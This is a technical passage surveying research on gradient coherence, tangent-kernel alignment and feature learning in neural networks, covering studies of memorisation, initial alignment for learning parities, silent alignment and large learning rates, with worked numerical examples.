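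Whether gradient alignment among training examples indicates alignment with unseen examples depends on how the parameters were chosen. At random initialisation, the parameters are independent of the training sample, so training and unseen examples are interchangeable. The mean inner product between the gradients of two training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean inner product between the gradients of a training example and an unseen one. The same reasoning applies to each new batch in a run that uses every example only once.

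Once a network has trained on a set of examples, they are no longer interchangeable with new ones. When the network fits the training set exactly, every training gradient is zero, but an unseen example that it gets wrong still has a large gradient. This difference can't be detected by measuring the training set alone. Measuring agreement among held-out examples helps only partly, because a training step affects test loss through the inner products between training and test gradients.

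The second premise can also fail for particular inputs even when it holds on average. Suppose the two-example model has a third parameter, the training inputs have output gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an unseen input has output gradient (0, 0, 1). The unseen input's kernel value with each training input is zero, so its output stays at its initial value of 0 whatever the labels. Making the two training gradients identical would maximise their agreement but would not change this prediction.

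Random sampling limits how much these inputs raise average test error. If they made up 1 per cent of all inputs, a training set of 100 examples would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a training set of 1,000 would have a 0.004 per cent chance. Random sampling gives no such protection for inputs that are very rare or come from a different distribution.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) disputes the third premise. It points out that the gradients of many examples share a direction at the very start, when the network misclassifies most of them. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the overall gradient. Under a fixed kernel, the fall in coherence reflects a similar change. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that well-fitted examples drop out of the average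 and use this to explain why stopping early can help. A network that trains to zero loss and still generalises is harder for them to explain. Late steps with low coherence may do little harm there, but coherence alone does not measure their effect on test error.

### Raising the scale of the initial weights

Mehta and colleagues found that changing only the standard deviation σ of the initial first-layer weights can take a two-layer network from making useful predictions on new data to failing completely. The network had 1,024 hidden units and no biases. They trained it using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 256 images, without weight decay or dropout. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

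With a sine activation, raising σ reduced test accuracy to chance on all three datasets, although the network still fitted every training label. Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorisation. The in-class Ω fell along with test accuracy. With ReLUs, raising σ also lowered test accuracy and alignment, but by less, and test accuracy then levelled off. Four-layer networks behaved similarly.

The kernel explains the result for the sine network. If the first-layer weights stay near their starting values, the network's predictions depend on the inner products between hidden activations. Mehta and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random weights, the size of this inner product per hidden unit is at most

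exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2).

For two inputs at a distance of 10, the limit is 0.61 when σ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² when σ = 1. With a large σ, each input is similar only to itself. Kernel regression can still fit any labels, but its prediction for a new input is close to zero because no training example is similar to that input. The second-layer loss gradients are proportional to the same hidden activations, so the gradients of different examples are also nearly orthogonal.

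The experiment therefore does not isolate alignment. Raising σ narrows the kernel, but it also makes training lazier, because the gradients become small compared with the weights. Either change could raise test error. Mehta and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate the two, in which they froze the first layer. This makes the network linear in its trainable weights, so its kernel stays exactly constant during training, whatever the value of σ. Extreme memorisation appeared only when σ was high enough, though these networks did not quite fit all their training labels. So laziness alone is not the cause, and the narrow kernel is the more likely explanation. A badly chosen learning rate does not explain the memorisation either, because large initial weights still led to it when Mehta and colleagues varied the first layer's learning rate over a wide range.

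ReLU networks need a different explanation, because multiplying the first-layer weights by s only multiplies the outputs by s. Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss function. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the outputs is p − y, where p contains the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the outputs are near zero, all classes are almost equally probable, and p − y is nearly the same for every image of a class. If the outputs are very large, p is close to 1 for one class and 0 for the others. If the network then assigns two images of the same class to different wrong classes, the cosine between their vectors p − y is only about 0.5.

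For the second layer, the cosine between two examples' loss gradients is the cosine between their gradients with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the cosine between their hidden activations. Scaling up the weights drives the cosine between activations towards zero in the sine network but does not change it in a ReLU network, which is consistent with the smaller fall in alignment with ReLUs. The ReLU network's kernel does not collapse either, because as s grows, the second layer's contribution dominates and the network approaches regression on fixed random ReLU features, under which different inputs can remain similar.

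Another confound for ReLUs is that large initial weights also produce large initial outputs. In the lazy regime, part of that random initial function remains on new inputs after training, which adds to test error even when the kernel suits the task. Mehta and colleagues suggest adjusting the loss to compensate for the scale, for example by dividing the outputs by a larger temperature before converting them to probabilities.

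Mehta and colleagues also tested whether alignment matters when the initial weights stay at their usual scale, using representation alignment, which replaces the loss gradients in Ω with the activations of the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, representation alignment was higher for a convolutional network than for the fully connected one, and higher again for two much deeper convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Shuffling the training labels lowered it. These comparisons go in the expected direction, but they involve only a few architectures, which differ in many ways besides alignment. They also note that lowering the initial scale stops helping generalisation below a certain point, even though alignment continues to rise.

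### Coherence on real and random data

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue from algorithmic stability rather than directly from the second premise. If many examples push the parameters in the same direction, replacing one of them barely changes the result. Directions that only one example supports are unstable, and moving the parameters along them amounts to memorising that example.

The simplest illustration is a linear model with four training examples. Each example has its own private feature, and all four share a feature that predicts the label. The labels lie along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 5, and its diagonal entries are 2, so nα is 2.5. Training gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each private feature a weight of 0.2. On an unseen example that has the shared feature and a new private one, the model's output is 80 per cent of the correct value. If the shared feature is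 removed from all the examples, nα is 1 and the output on the unseen example is zero.

In this linear model, coherence and kernel regression describe the same thing. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that reducing a network to kernel regression still leaves unexplained why the regression works on real data and not on random data. The formulas of Canatar, Simon and others explain this for a fixed kernel. A stronger objection is that practical networks leave the lazy regime.

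A second version of the model gives each feature a weight that is the product of two parameters, both starting at 0.01. In this version, nα rises from 2.5 to nearly its maximum of 4, and the generalisation gap almost disappears. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter in the product, so the shared feature's two parameters increase each other's gradients and grow much faster than the rest. The tangent kernel therefore gives more and more weight to the shared feature, which cannot happen if the kernel is fixed.

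Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a version in which Gaussian noise replaced the images. Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. On samples of 50,000 real images, nα rose from about 1 to 40 in the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while most of the loss fell, and returned to about 1. On noise images it usually stayed below 5. The rise on real images suggests the kernel changed, although the fixed-kernel calculation assumed the squared loss, so it does not strictly apply to this classifier.

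These values are less impressive as averages over pairs. If all the gradients had the same length, nα = 20 among 50,000 examples would correspond to a mean cosine of only 0.0004. This weakens the theorem that connects coherence to the generalisation gap, which bounds the expected size of the gap by

(L²/n) Σ η_t A_t √(2(1 − α_t)).

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, α_t is the coherence just before that step, and L is a constant that bounds the size of the gradients. The proof compares two copies of the network whose training sets differ in one example. Each time that example comes up, the copies may move apart by an amount that depends on the difference between two examples' gradients. High coherence limits this difference on average. The factor A_t accounts for the fact that later steps can magnify the separation, so high coherence matters more early in training than late.

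With α = 0.0004, the factor √(1 − α) is 0.9998, so the measured coherence lowers the bound by about 0.02 per cent. Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge that the bound is extremely loose and useful only qualitatively. The bound cannot account for the difference between real and random data in their experiment.

*Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (Chatterjee, 2020) measured gradient alignment in residual and Inception networks trained on ImageNet images with random labels. The alignment measure nα should be close to 1 if a network fits each image separately, but it reached the hundreds during training. The networks had found patterns common to many examples, even though nothing they learned about the labels could generalise.

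This is less strange given that randomly labelled images still have much in common as images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) show analytically that training on random labels aligns the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of a network's parameters with those of its data. The gradients of different examples can therefore align in adapting the network to the images, even if the examples share no rule that predicts new labels.

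In 2022 Chatterjee and Zielinski addressed this kind of difficulty by measuring coherence in each layer separately. They had found that AlexNet also reached an nα of about 40 when trained on noise images, although with real images nα peaked earlier and more than twice as high. In the first layer, nα on noise was about 1, which is consistent with fitting each image separately. The later, fully connected layers had similar coherence on real and noise images. Coherence over the whole network is a weighted average of the layers' values, so high values in the later layers can hide memorisation in the first.

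A small linear network reproduces the effect. Its first layer memorises four unrelated examples and has nα = 1. All four examples then need the same change in the second layer, so nα there is 4. A high value in the second layer therefore does not show whether the features it receives will generalise. This explains how coherence can be high without generalisation. It also weakens the theory's predictions, because a high value for the whole network no longer implies a small generalisation gap. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe finding a measure that accounts for the layers as an open problem.

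Comparisons within one dataset support the theory better. When half the ImageNet labels were random, the correctly labelled images had higher coherence than the others, and ResNet-50 learned them faster. Similarly, a group of images that the network reliably learned early had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap than a group it learned late. When trained on one image at a time, however, the network needed about the same number of steps for both groups, so the early images were easier because of their relation to other images.

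### Suppressing gradients that few examples share

If gradient directions shared by few examples cause memorisation, removing them should reduce it. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by splitting each update into three small batches and, for each parameter, using the median of the three gradients instead of the mean. A large value in only one batch then has little influence.

On ImageNet, using the median reduced ResNet-50's generalisation gap from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points. When noise replaced half the images, using the median reduced the gap from 77.13 to 25.90 points, and the network fitted the real images but not the noise. When noise replaced all the images, the network did not learn its training set at all.

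These results are good evidence that memorisation depends on directions that few examples share, but weaker evidence about test accuracy. In the half-noise experiment, ordinary training fitted nearly all the training data, so a gap of 77.13 points implies a test accuracy of about 23 per cent. With the median, training accuracy was just under 50 per cent, which implies a test accuracy of at most about 24 per cent. Almost all of the reduction in the gap therefore came from fitting less of the training set. In the experiment on unaltered images, the same calculation gives an improvement in test accuracy of at most about four points.

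In a related experiment on MNIST, clipping the most extreme per-example values also reduced overfitting to wrong labels, and stronger clipping reduced it further. But heavy clipping sometimes made training unstable and caused accuracy to fall after a certain point.

### Alignment with the weights

Comparing the gradients of every pair of examples takes a lot of computation. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) instead compares each example's gradient g_i with the network's weight vector w. The example's score is the cosine between w and −g_i, the direction that lowers the example's loss. The paper uses only the final layer, where the gradient takes little extra computation.

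The idea comes from theory about training with cross-entropy on perfectly classifiable data, where the weights eventually settle into a fixed direction and the gradients line up with it. If the scores average γ, the mean cosine over all pairs of gradients, including each gradient with itself, is at least γ². A high mean cosine does not imply a high γ, because the gradients can point in the same direction while being at right angles to the weights. In the two-example model, γ is 0.95 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.32 for (1, −1).

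Hölzl and colleagues divide the average score by the scores' excess kurtosis plus 1.2. Excess kurtosis measures how strongly extreme values affect a distribution and is zero for a Gaussian. The division lowers the measure when a few unusual examples have extreme scores. The constant 1.2 is meant to keep the denominator from becoming negative, but it does not guarantee this. If the scores fell into two tight groups of equal size, the excess kurtosis would be −2 and the denominator −0.8.

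As a rule for stopping training, the measure matched or outperformed most of the rules based on held-out data. The tests used a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, and ImageNet. On ImageNet, using the measure reduced training speed only from 1,867 to 1,861 images a second. This makes it a practical way to choose when to stop, especially when labelled data are scarce.

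That success is weaker support for a general link between alignment and test error, because a rule that can identify the best moment within one run may not explain why one network generalises better than another. In a lazy network, the weights also stay close to their random starting values, so a gradient would usually be almost at right angles to them however well the network generalised. Using the change in the weights since initialisation instead would avoid this problem.

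### Keeping the distance and randomising the direction

Kwag and colleagues ran the most controlled test of gradient agreement. In experiments on images of cars and trucks, they compared two copies of a training run, one held at the sharpness limit 2/η and one released from it. They had shifted 50 of the training images far from the centre of their class. In the main version, all 50 moved away from the opposite class along the line between the two class centres. In the control, each moved equally far in its own random direction at right angles to that line. Both versions used the same labels and group size, and the median distance from the class centre was 69.4 in one and 70.3 in the other.

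The test changes the kernel similarities between different shifted images while roughly preserving each image's similarity to itself. With a shared direction, the shifted images' gradients added up and dominated the direction of greatest curvature. With random directions, the squared projection of the group's mean gradient on that direction fell about tenfold. The researchers attribute the loss of the shifted images' advantage to this fall.

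The projection falls when the gradients point in different directions. If m gradients of length a all point along the direction of greatest curvature, the squared projection of their mean onto that direction is a², whatever the value of m. If they point in independent random directions in d dimensions, it averages a²/(md). For 50 gradients in 100 dimensions, this average is 5,000 times smaller than a².

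Gradient length matters as well. With cross-entropy instead of the squared loss, the shifted images' gradients still pointed in the direction of greatest curvature but became very short once the network classified those images confidently. Mislabelled images then had the advantage because their gradients stayed large. A cosine would not have shown this change, which supports including gradient lengths in measures such as Ω.

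The experiment shows that gradient agreement affects which training examples a network fits, but its evidence about unseen examples is preliminary and comes from single runs. On cat and dog images, when the training images were shifted far enough to dominate the curvature, the copy held at the sharpness limit had lower error on test images shifted a long way in the same direction. When the training shift was smaller and images near the class boundary dominated the curvature, that copy had higher error on the far-shifted test images. The comparison varied the size of the training shift but not its direction, so it does not test whether examples with aligned gradients generalise better than equally distant examples without aligned gradients.

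## Alignment between the tangent kernel and the target

The standard measure of how well a kernel matches a target comes from averaging inner products between gradients. This average is also the squared length of a gradient, so gradient norm and gradient alignment can be the same quantity at the start of training.

### One quantity for gradient norm and gradient alignment

Write y(x) for the target function, so that y_i = y(x_i). Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, define the alignment of the target with the tangent kernel as

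α(y) = E[y(x) k(x, x′) y(x′)],

where x and x′ are independent random inputs. It is large if inputs that the kernel treats as similar tend to have the same label. Their lemma gives a second form:

α(y) = ‖E[y(x) ∇f(x)]‖².

To prove this, we replace k(x, x′) with ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), so the expression inside the average becomes the inner product of y(x)∇f(x) and y(x′)∇f(x′). Because x and x′ are independent, the average of this inner product is the inner product of the two averages, which are the same vector.

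If the network's initial output is zero, each residual is the negative of the label, and the loss gradient over the whole input distribution is −E[y(x)∇f(x)]. The squared norm of this gradient is therefore α(y), which is also the mean inner product between the loss gradients of two random examples. Dividing α(y) by the mean squared norm of the per-example loss gradients gives Chatterjee and Zielinski's coherence, which they also call α.

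On a training set, the estimate of α(y) is yᵀKy/n². In the two-example model it is 0.9 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, −1). These equal the initial squared gradient norms found earlier. The estimate includes the terms that pair each example with itself, so for random labels of +1 and −1 it averages tr K/n² instead of zero.

### Alignment and the kernel norm

Let λ_j be the kernel's eigenvalues and c_j the target's coefficients on its eigenfunctions, as in the average-case theory. Then

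α(y) = Σ λ_j c_j² and ‖y‖²_K = Σ c_j²/λ_j.

The second quantity is the squared kernel norm, the counterpart of yᵀK⁻¹y for the whole input distribution. A small kernel norm guarantees a small generalisation gap for kernel regression. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ c_j²)² is at most the product of the two sums, so

‖y‖²_K ≥ ‖y‖⁴ / α(y),

where ‖y‖² is the mean square of the target, which is 1 for labels of +1 and −1.

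A target with low alignment must have a large kernel norm, but a target with high alignment can have one too. Suppose 99 per cent of a target's mean square lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, and the other 1 per cent along one with eigenvalue 0.000001. The alignment is 0.99, but the squared kernel norm is about 10,001, far above the lower bound of 1.01 for that alignment. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call high alignment a good proxy for a small norm. This holds if the target is a single eigenfunction, because the alignment α then equals the eigenvalue λ and the squared norm is 1/λ, but it does not hold in general.

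The bound based on the norm can also overestimate test error. A model that learned only the first eigenfunction in this example would have a squared error of 0.01, so high alignment can accompany low test error even when the bound is too large to be useful.

Multiplying a network's output by ten multiplies α(y) by 100 without changing the function that kernel regression learns. Studies of training therefore usually report a normalised alignment,

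A = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖y‖² is now the sum of the squared labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A reaches 1 only if K is proportional to yyᵀ. In the two-example model it is 0.99 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.11 for (1, −1).

### Ranking tasks by their alignment

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether alignment at initialisation predicts which tasks are hard for real networks. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the small convolutional network LeNet, and the residual network ResNet-18. For each network, they computed the eigenvectors of the initial tangent kernel on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then created each task by relabelling the images with the sign of one eigenvector, so the tasks differed only in their labels.

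Validation accuracy fell steadily from the leading eigenvectors to the later ones for both the networks and their linearisations. The networks also needed more steps to fit the later eigenvectors and moved further from their initial weights. The same tasks were harder for both kinds of model, but the linearised models were much more accurate. On MNIST the order of difficulty was similar, but the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearisation crossed near the 500th eigenvector.

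These tasks favour the linearised models because they are drawn from those models' own kernel. A second set of tasks used linear targets, y(x) = u·x for a direction u. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, integration by parts gives E[(u·x)∇f(x)] = Mu, where M is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input. The alignment is therefore ‖Mu‖², and the right singular vectors of M, in decreasing order of singular value, are the directions from most to least aligned.

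Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built classification tasks in which only the position along one direction indicated the class, with noise in all the others. Convolutional networks were more accurate when that direction had high alignment with the tangent kernel, but this time they were much more accurate than their linearisations. Alignment can thus rank related tasks by difficulty for a given architecture, but it does not predict the accuracy on any of them or whether the network or its linearisation will do better.

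### How the kernel turns during training

The same researchers then tracked the kernel while networks learned to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. They projected the label vector onto the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors and measured the projection's length as a percentage of the label vector's length.

| Network | Projection before training | Projection after training | Test accuracy |
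|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| LeNet | 25.8 | 83.0 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7 | 96.7 | 81.4 |

In a linearised network the first two columns would be equal. The kernel changed mainly along one axis. After LeNet learned the 500th eigenvector of its initial kernel, α had risen far more for that eigenvector than for any other among the first 1,000. It also rose for the others because the output gradients grew overall, but their relative alignments hardly changed.

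To test whether the kernel's turn towards the target improves generalisation, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models on the 400th eigenvector: a ResNet-18, its linearisation at initialisation, and a linear model that used the trained ResNet-18's output gradients as features. The third model fitted the training labels much faster than the second, but its test accuracy was much lower and about the same as the ResNet-18's. The two linear models differed only in their kernels, so the change in the kernel explains both the faster fitting and the lower test accuracy. Kernels taken after only a few passes through the data gave much worse test results than the initial kernel.

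By contrast, on the task with two groups of five classes, the change in the tangent kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some architectures. The change always aligns the kernel more closely with the training labels, but whether this helps on new images depends on the task.

### Initial alignment as a condition for learning

In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) studied whether training can create alignment in a network that starts with almost none. The inputs were n random bits, each +1 or −1. For each neuron, they averaged the squared correlation between its output and the target over random initial weights. The largest of these averages is the initial alignment, or INAL, which is a different measure from α.

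They prove that if INAL shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, noisy gradient descent cannot learn an extended version of the target in a polynomial number of steps. The extended version has the same labels but slightly more than n inputs, and the extra ones are irrelevant. The result covers fully connected networks of polynomial size with independent, identically distributed initial weights. Even a correlation with the target that shrinks only polynomially is out of reach. The proof has four steps:

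1. A random neuron with a suitable activation function, such as a ReLU, has a non-negligible correlation with any product of a fixed number of input bits.
2. If INAL is negligible, the target therefore contains almost none of these low-degree products.
3. Shuffling the inputs of the extended target produces many functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another.
4. A fully connected network treats all the shuffled versions alike, so if it could learn one it could learn them all. An earlier theorem shows that noisy gradient descent cannot do this.

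*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) adds that targets with negligible INAL are noise-sensitive, meaning small random changes to the input bits make the output unpredictable.

In an experiment with 100 input bits, INAL was about a twentieth as large for the product of three bits as for a majority vote, and a two-layer network trained for 100 passes generalised poorly on the product. This illustrates slow learning rather than the impossibility in the theorem, because a product of three bits has non-negligible INAL and gradient descent can learn it in polynomial time. The theorem also does not cover the parity of all the bits, because shuffling the input bits does not change their parity.

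Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, settle much of this remaining case using a measure that equals the average of α over random initialisations. They take the average loss gradient on the true target, subtract the average loss gradient on random labels, and average the squared length of the difference over initialisations. For the squared loss, the two gradients are E[(f − y)∇f] and E[f∇f], so their difference is −E[y∇f], whose squared length is α(y) even if the initial output is not zero. The same is true of the correlation loss, −y(x)f(x), which most of their theorems use.

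If the measure stays below ε at the initial weights and at nearby noisy versions of them, then after T steps with gradient noise of size τ the accuracy is at most

1/2 + T√ε/(2τ).

With a million steps, τ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, this is 50.5 per cent. The proof compares the real run with one on random labels. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient on random labels is zero, so the second run only accumulates noise around the initial weights. If α is tiny throughout that region, the noise hides the difference between the two runs, and the network learns nothing. The proof also holds when the hidden layers train, so low initial alignment can prevent learning outside the lazy regime too.

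Whether a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs can learn parity then depends on how its first-layer weights start.

| Initial first-layer weights | Parity to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 at random | All inputs except a fixed number | Perfect accuracy in polynomially many steps |
| The same, plus Gaussian noise of order 1/d or less | All inputs | Learned in polynomially many steps |
| The same, plus Gaussian noise above some constant size | All inputs | No better than chance |
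| Gaussian | At least half the inputs | No better than chance |

The first result is for training only the output weights with the correlation loss, and the second is for the hinge loss. The last two are for noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss. The behaviour at noise levels between order 1/d and the constant is an open question.

The +1 or −1 weights work because a hidden unit's weighted sum of inputs, w·x, then determines the parity, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. Flipping any single input changes w·x by exactly 2 and reverses the parity. With ten inputs and no bias, the average product of a ReLU unit's output and the parity is 0.137 in absolute value, whichever +1 or −1 weights the unit has, and it shrinks only as 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. With Gaussian weights, each flip changes w·x by a different amount, and the average product is exponentially small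 in d.

The first layer can stay frozen, so the positive result also concerns a fixed kernel. It is consistent with the earlier limit on learning parity with a fully connected network's tangent kernel, because these unusual weights produce a different kernel.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden layers on 50 inputs using the hinge loss. Test accuracy fell as the noise in the initial weights grew. Training also failed when the initial weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when they were +1 and −1 with a fraction set to zero.

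### Why alignment grows

The tangent kernel often becomes more aligned with the labels when networks train outside the lazy regime. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, as it learned CIFAR-10. By the time the network fitted all the training images, the kernel's average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold, and the largest eigenvalues had grown fastest. The effective rank, which estimates how many eigenvalues matter, fell early in training to less than a tenth of its initial value. The kernel's normalised alignment with the class labels rose.

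Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, explain the rise with a model in which the features themselves change so as to speed up the fall in the loss. Let r be the vector of residuals and γ the speed at which features adapt. With a suitable unit of time,

dr/dt = −K r and dK/dt = γ(K r rᵀ + r rᵀ K).

The first equation implies that r rᵀ changes at the rate −(K r rᵀ + r rᵀ K), so K + γ r rᵀ stays constant. If the output starts at zero, r rᵀ begins as yyᵀ and ends at zero, and the final kernel is

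K_final = K_0 + γ yyᵀ.

In the two-example model with labels y = (1, −1) and γ = 1, adding γyyᵀ to the kernel raises the eigenvalue of the slow pattern from 0.2 to 2.2 and the normalised alignment from 0.11 to 0.77.

Real networks do not adjust their features explicitly in this way, but Shan and Bordelon derive a similar result for deep linear networks that start with small weights. The final kernel is proportional to K_0 + L yyᵀ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so deeper networks should align more. Deeper ReLU networks trained on MNIST did align more. In another MNIST experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 500 units learned faster than a model using the network's initial kernel, even when the researchers scaled that kernel to the final kernel's size. The change in the kernel's shape therefore accounts for part of the speed.

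In classifiers with several outputs, each output has its own kernel. Shan and Bordelon found that in ReLU networks each of these kernels aligned most with its own class. They prove that this cannot happen in linear networks under a mild symmetry condition.

In *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023) also let the features of a linear model change during training. They show that this is equivalent to fitting the data with a penalty that favours approximately low-rank solutions, and they use this equivalence to refine the account of kernel alignment for targets that the tangent features represent poorly.

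### Silent alignment

Sometimes the kernel finishes turning before the loss has noticeably fallen. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. Their main example is a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a·Wx, whose tangent kernel is

k(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖a‖² x·x′.

Suppose the target is sβ·x, where β is a unit vector and s the strength of the signal, and the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. If the initial weights have a small scale σ, the output is close to zero at first, and

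da/dt ≈ sWβ and dW/dt ≈ s aβᵀ.

Each layer makes the other grow, and W grows only along β. After a time of about 1/s, the kernel has the shape x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′), although the weights are still small. The loss starts to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel reaches this shape at about time 1 and the loss starts to fall at about time 9.

From then on, the kernel only grows in scale, which changes how fast the network trains but not the function it learns. The trained network is therefore close to kernel regression with its final kernel, even though that kernel is very different from the initial one.

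A two-layer ReLU network behaved similarly on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. Its alignment settled at about time 50, before the loss began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images, unlike regression with the initial kernel.

The effect depends strongly on whitening. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the first layer initially turns towards a mixture of β and the high-variance directions, then turns again while the loss is falling. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel reproduced a ReLU network's outputs less accurately, though still much better than the initial kernel.

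Silent alignment makes a trained network easier to describe, but it cannot be used to predict test error before training, because the final kernel can only be obtained by training the network. That kernel also depends on the training labels, while the average-case formulas assume a kernel chosen independently of the labels.

### Large learning rates

These explanations use gradient flow or small steps. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability, where the learning rate η is large enough for the sharpness to reach 2/η and oscillate around it. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and stopped every run at roughly the same training loss. Larger learning rates gave higher normalised alignment.

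Most of the increase came while the sharpness was falling. The table follows one run with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Sharpness | Average change in alignment per step |
|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | Falling | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | Rising | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | Falling | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | Rising | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | Falling | +0.0065 |

Vision transformers and VGG-11 showed the same pattern. Higher learning rates also went with higher alignment in a residual network, in a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews, and under stochastic gradient descent.

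Jiang, Cohen and Li explain the pattern in a two-layer linear network. After an early phase, its kernel matrix on the training inputs is approximately

K = c² XᵀX + vvᵀ,

where X contains the inputs as columns, c is the size of the output weights, and v is a vector that comes to point along the labels. The sharpness is nearly proportional to c². When it exceeds 2/η, the residual oscillates with growing size along the leading eigenvector of XᵀX. This pushes c² down, but a term of order η², which is absent from gradient flow, makes ‖v‖² grow. The kernel then contains more of the label pattern relative to the rest. The analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable.

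One experiment tested the role of sharpness in non-linear networks by approximating the average path of gradient descent with gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness. When the penalty was removed at several points on this path, alignment was then lower than on the original path. This is good evidence that limiting sharpness increases alignment, but the evidence about generalisation is much weaker. In one comparison of learning rates from 0.8 to 1.2, test loss after equivalent amounts of training was 1.211 at the lowest rate and 1.199 at the highest.

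### What a rise in alignment indicates

A rise in normalised alignment shows that the kernel has changed shape, so the network is not in the lazy regime. The new kernel usually fits the training labels faster but may generalise no better than the old one.

Suppose training adds the term γh(x)h(x′) to the initial kernel, where h is the function that regression with the initial kernel would learn. On the training inputs h equals the labels, so the kernel matrix becomes K_0 + γyyᵀ, as in Shan and Bordelon's model. Regression with the new kernel still learns exactly h, for any γ. In the two-example model with labels (1, −1) and γ = 1, both kernels predict −1.8 for the unseen input with output gradient (0.6, 0.8), although the normalised alignment is 0.11 for the initial kernel and 0.77 for the new one. The linear networks of Atanasov and colleagues are an example, since regression with the kernel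 from any point on the training path gives the same final function.

In the same example, yᵀK⁻¹y falls from 10 to 0.91 but no prediction changes, so a lower value for a trained kernel does not by itself imply lower test error. Jiang, Cohen and Li observed a similar fall, after normalisation, and used the bound of Arora and colleagues to connect it with better generalisation, but that bound applies to a kernel fixed before training.

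Alignment with the training labels can also rise when the labels are random and there is nothing to generalise, as Shan and Bordelon derived and observed in two-layer ReLU networks. Alignment on held-out inputs with their true labels is more informative. Baratin and colleagues trained networks with many of the training labels randomised. While the network was still improving, alignment rose much higher on test images than on training images, and in individual layers it tended to peak at the same time as test accuracy. The effective rank began to rise again as the network started to overfit.

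Even held-out alignment is partly a measure of test performance, because the added term γh(x)h(x′) raises α on new inputs by γ(E[y(x)h(x)])², which is large only if h already predicts the target well. Finding out whether the change in the kernel improved generalisation requires comparing the test errors of regression with the initial and final kernels, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did.

Baratin and colleagues warn that alignment may encourage reliance on shortcuts because it favours a few highly predictive features. Measuring alignment on held-out inputs from the training distribution cannot reveal this reliance. In Waterbirds, for example, the background predicts the type of bird in most training images, so a kernel that came to rely on the background would also become better aligned with the labels of held-out images from the same distribution.

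## How feature-learning networks differ from fixed kernels

When training changes a network's tangent kernel, test error can fall, rise or stay the same. A network that adapts its features can learn some functions from thousands of examples, while a fixed kernel would need millions.

### What counts as feature learning

Simon and colleagues describe the definition of feature learning as much debated, but they say everyone agrees that training must change the network's hidden activations on a given input. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, turn this requirement into a definition for very wide networks. A network learns features if the typical change in the activations of its last hidden layer does not shrink to zero as the width grows, for at least one choice of training data, input and number of training steps.

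Activations can change without affecting what a classifier could do with them. If training rotated every activation vector in the same way, the inner products between them would stay the same, and so would the predictions of kernel regression on those activations. Yang and Hu rule this out in their setting by proving that the activations change if and only if their inner products do.

Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, sort the definitions into three families:

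- The features are the output gradients, so feature learning is a change in the tangent kernel.
- The features are the eigenfunctions of a different kernel, which compares inputs by their activations in the last hidden layer.
- A feature is a direction in a hidden layer's activation space that represents some property of the input.

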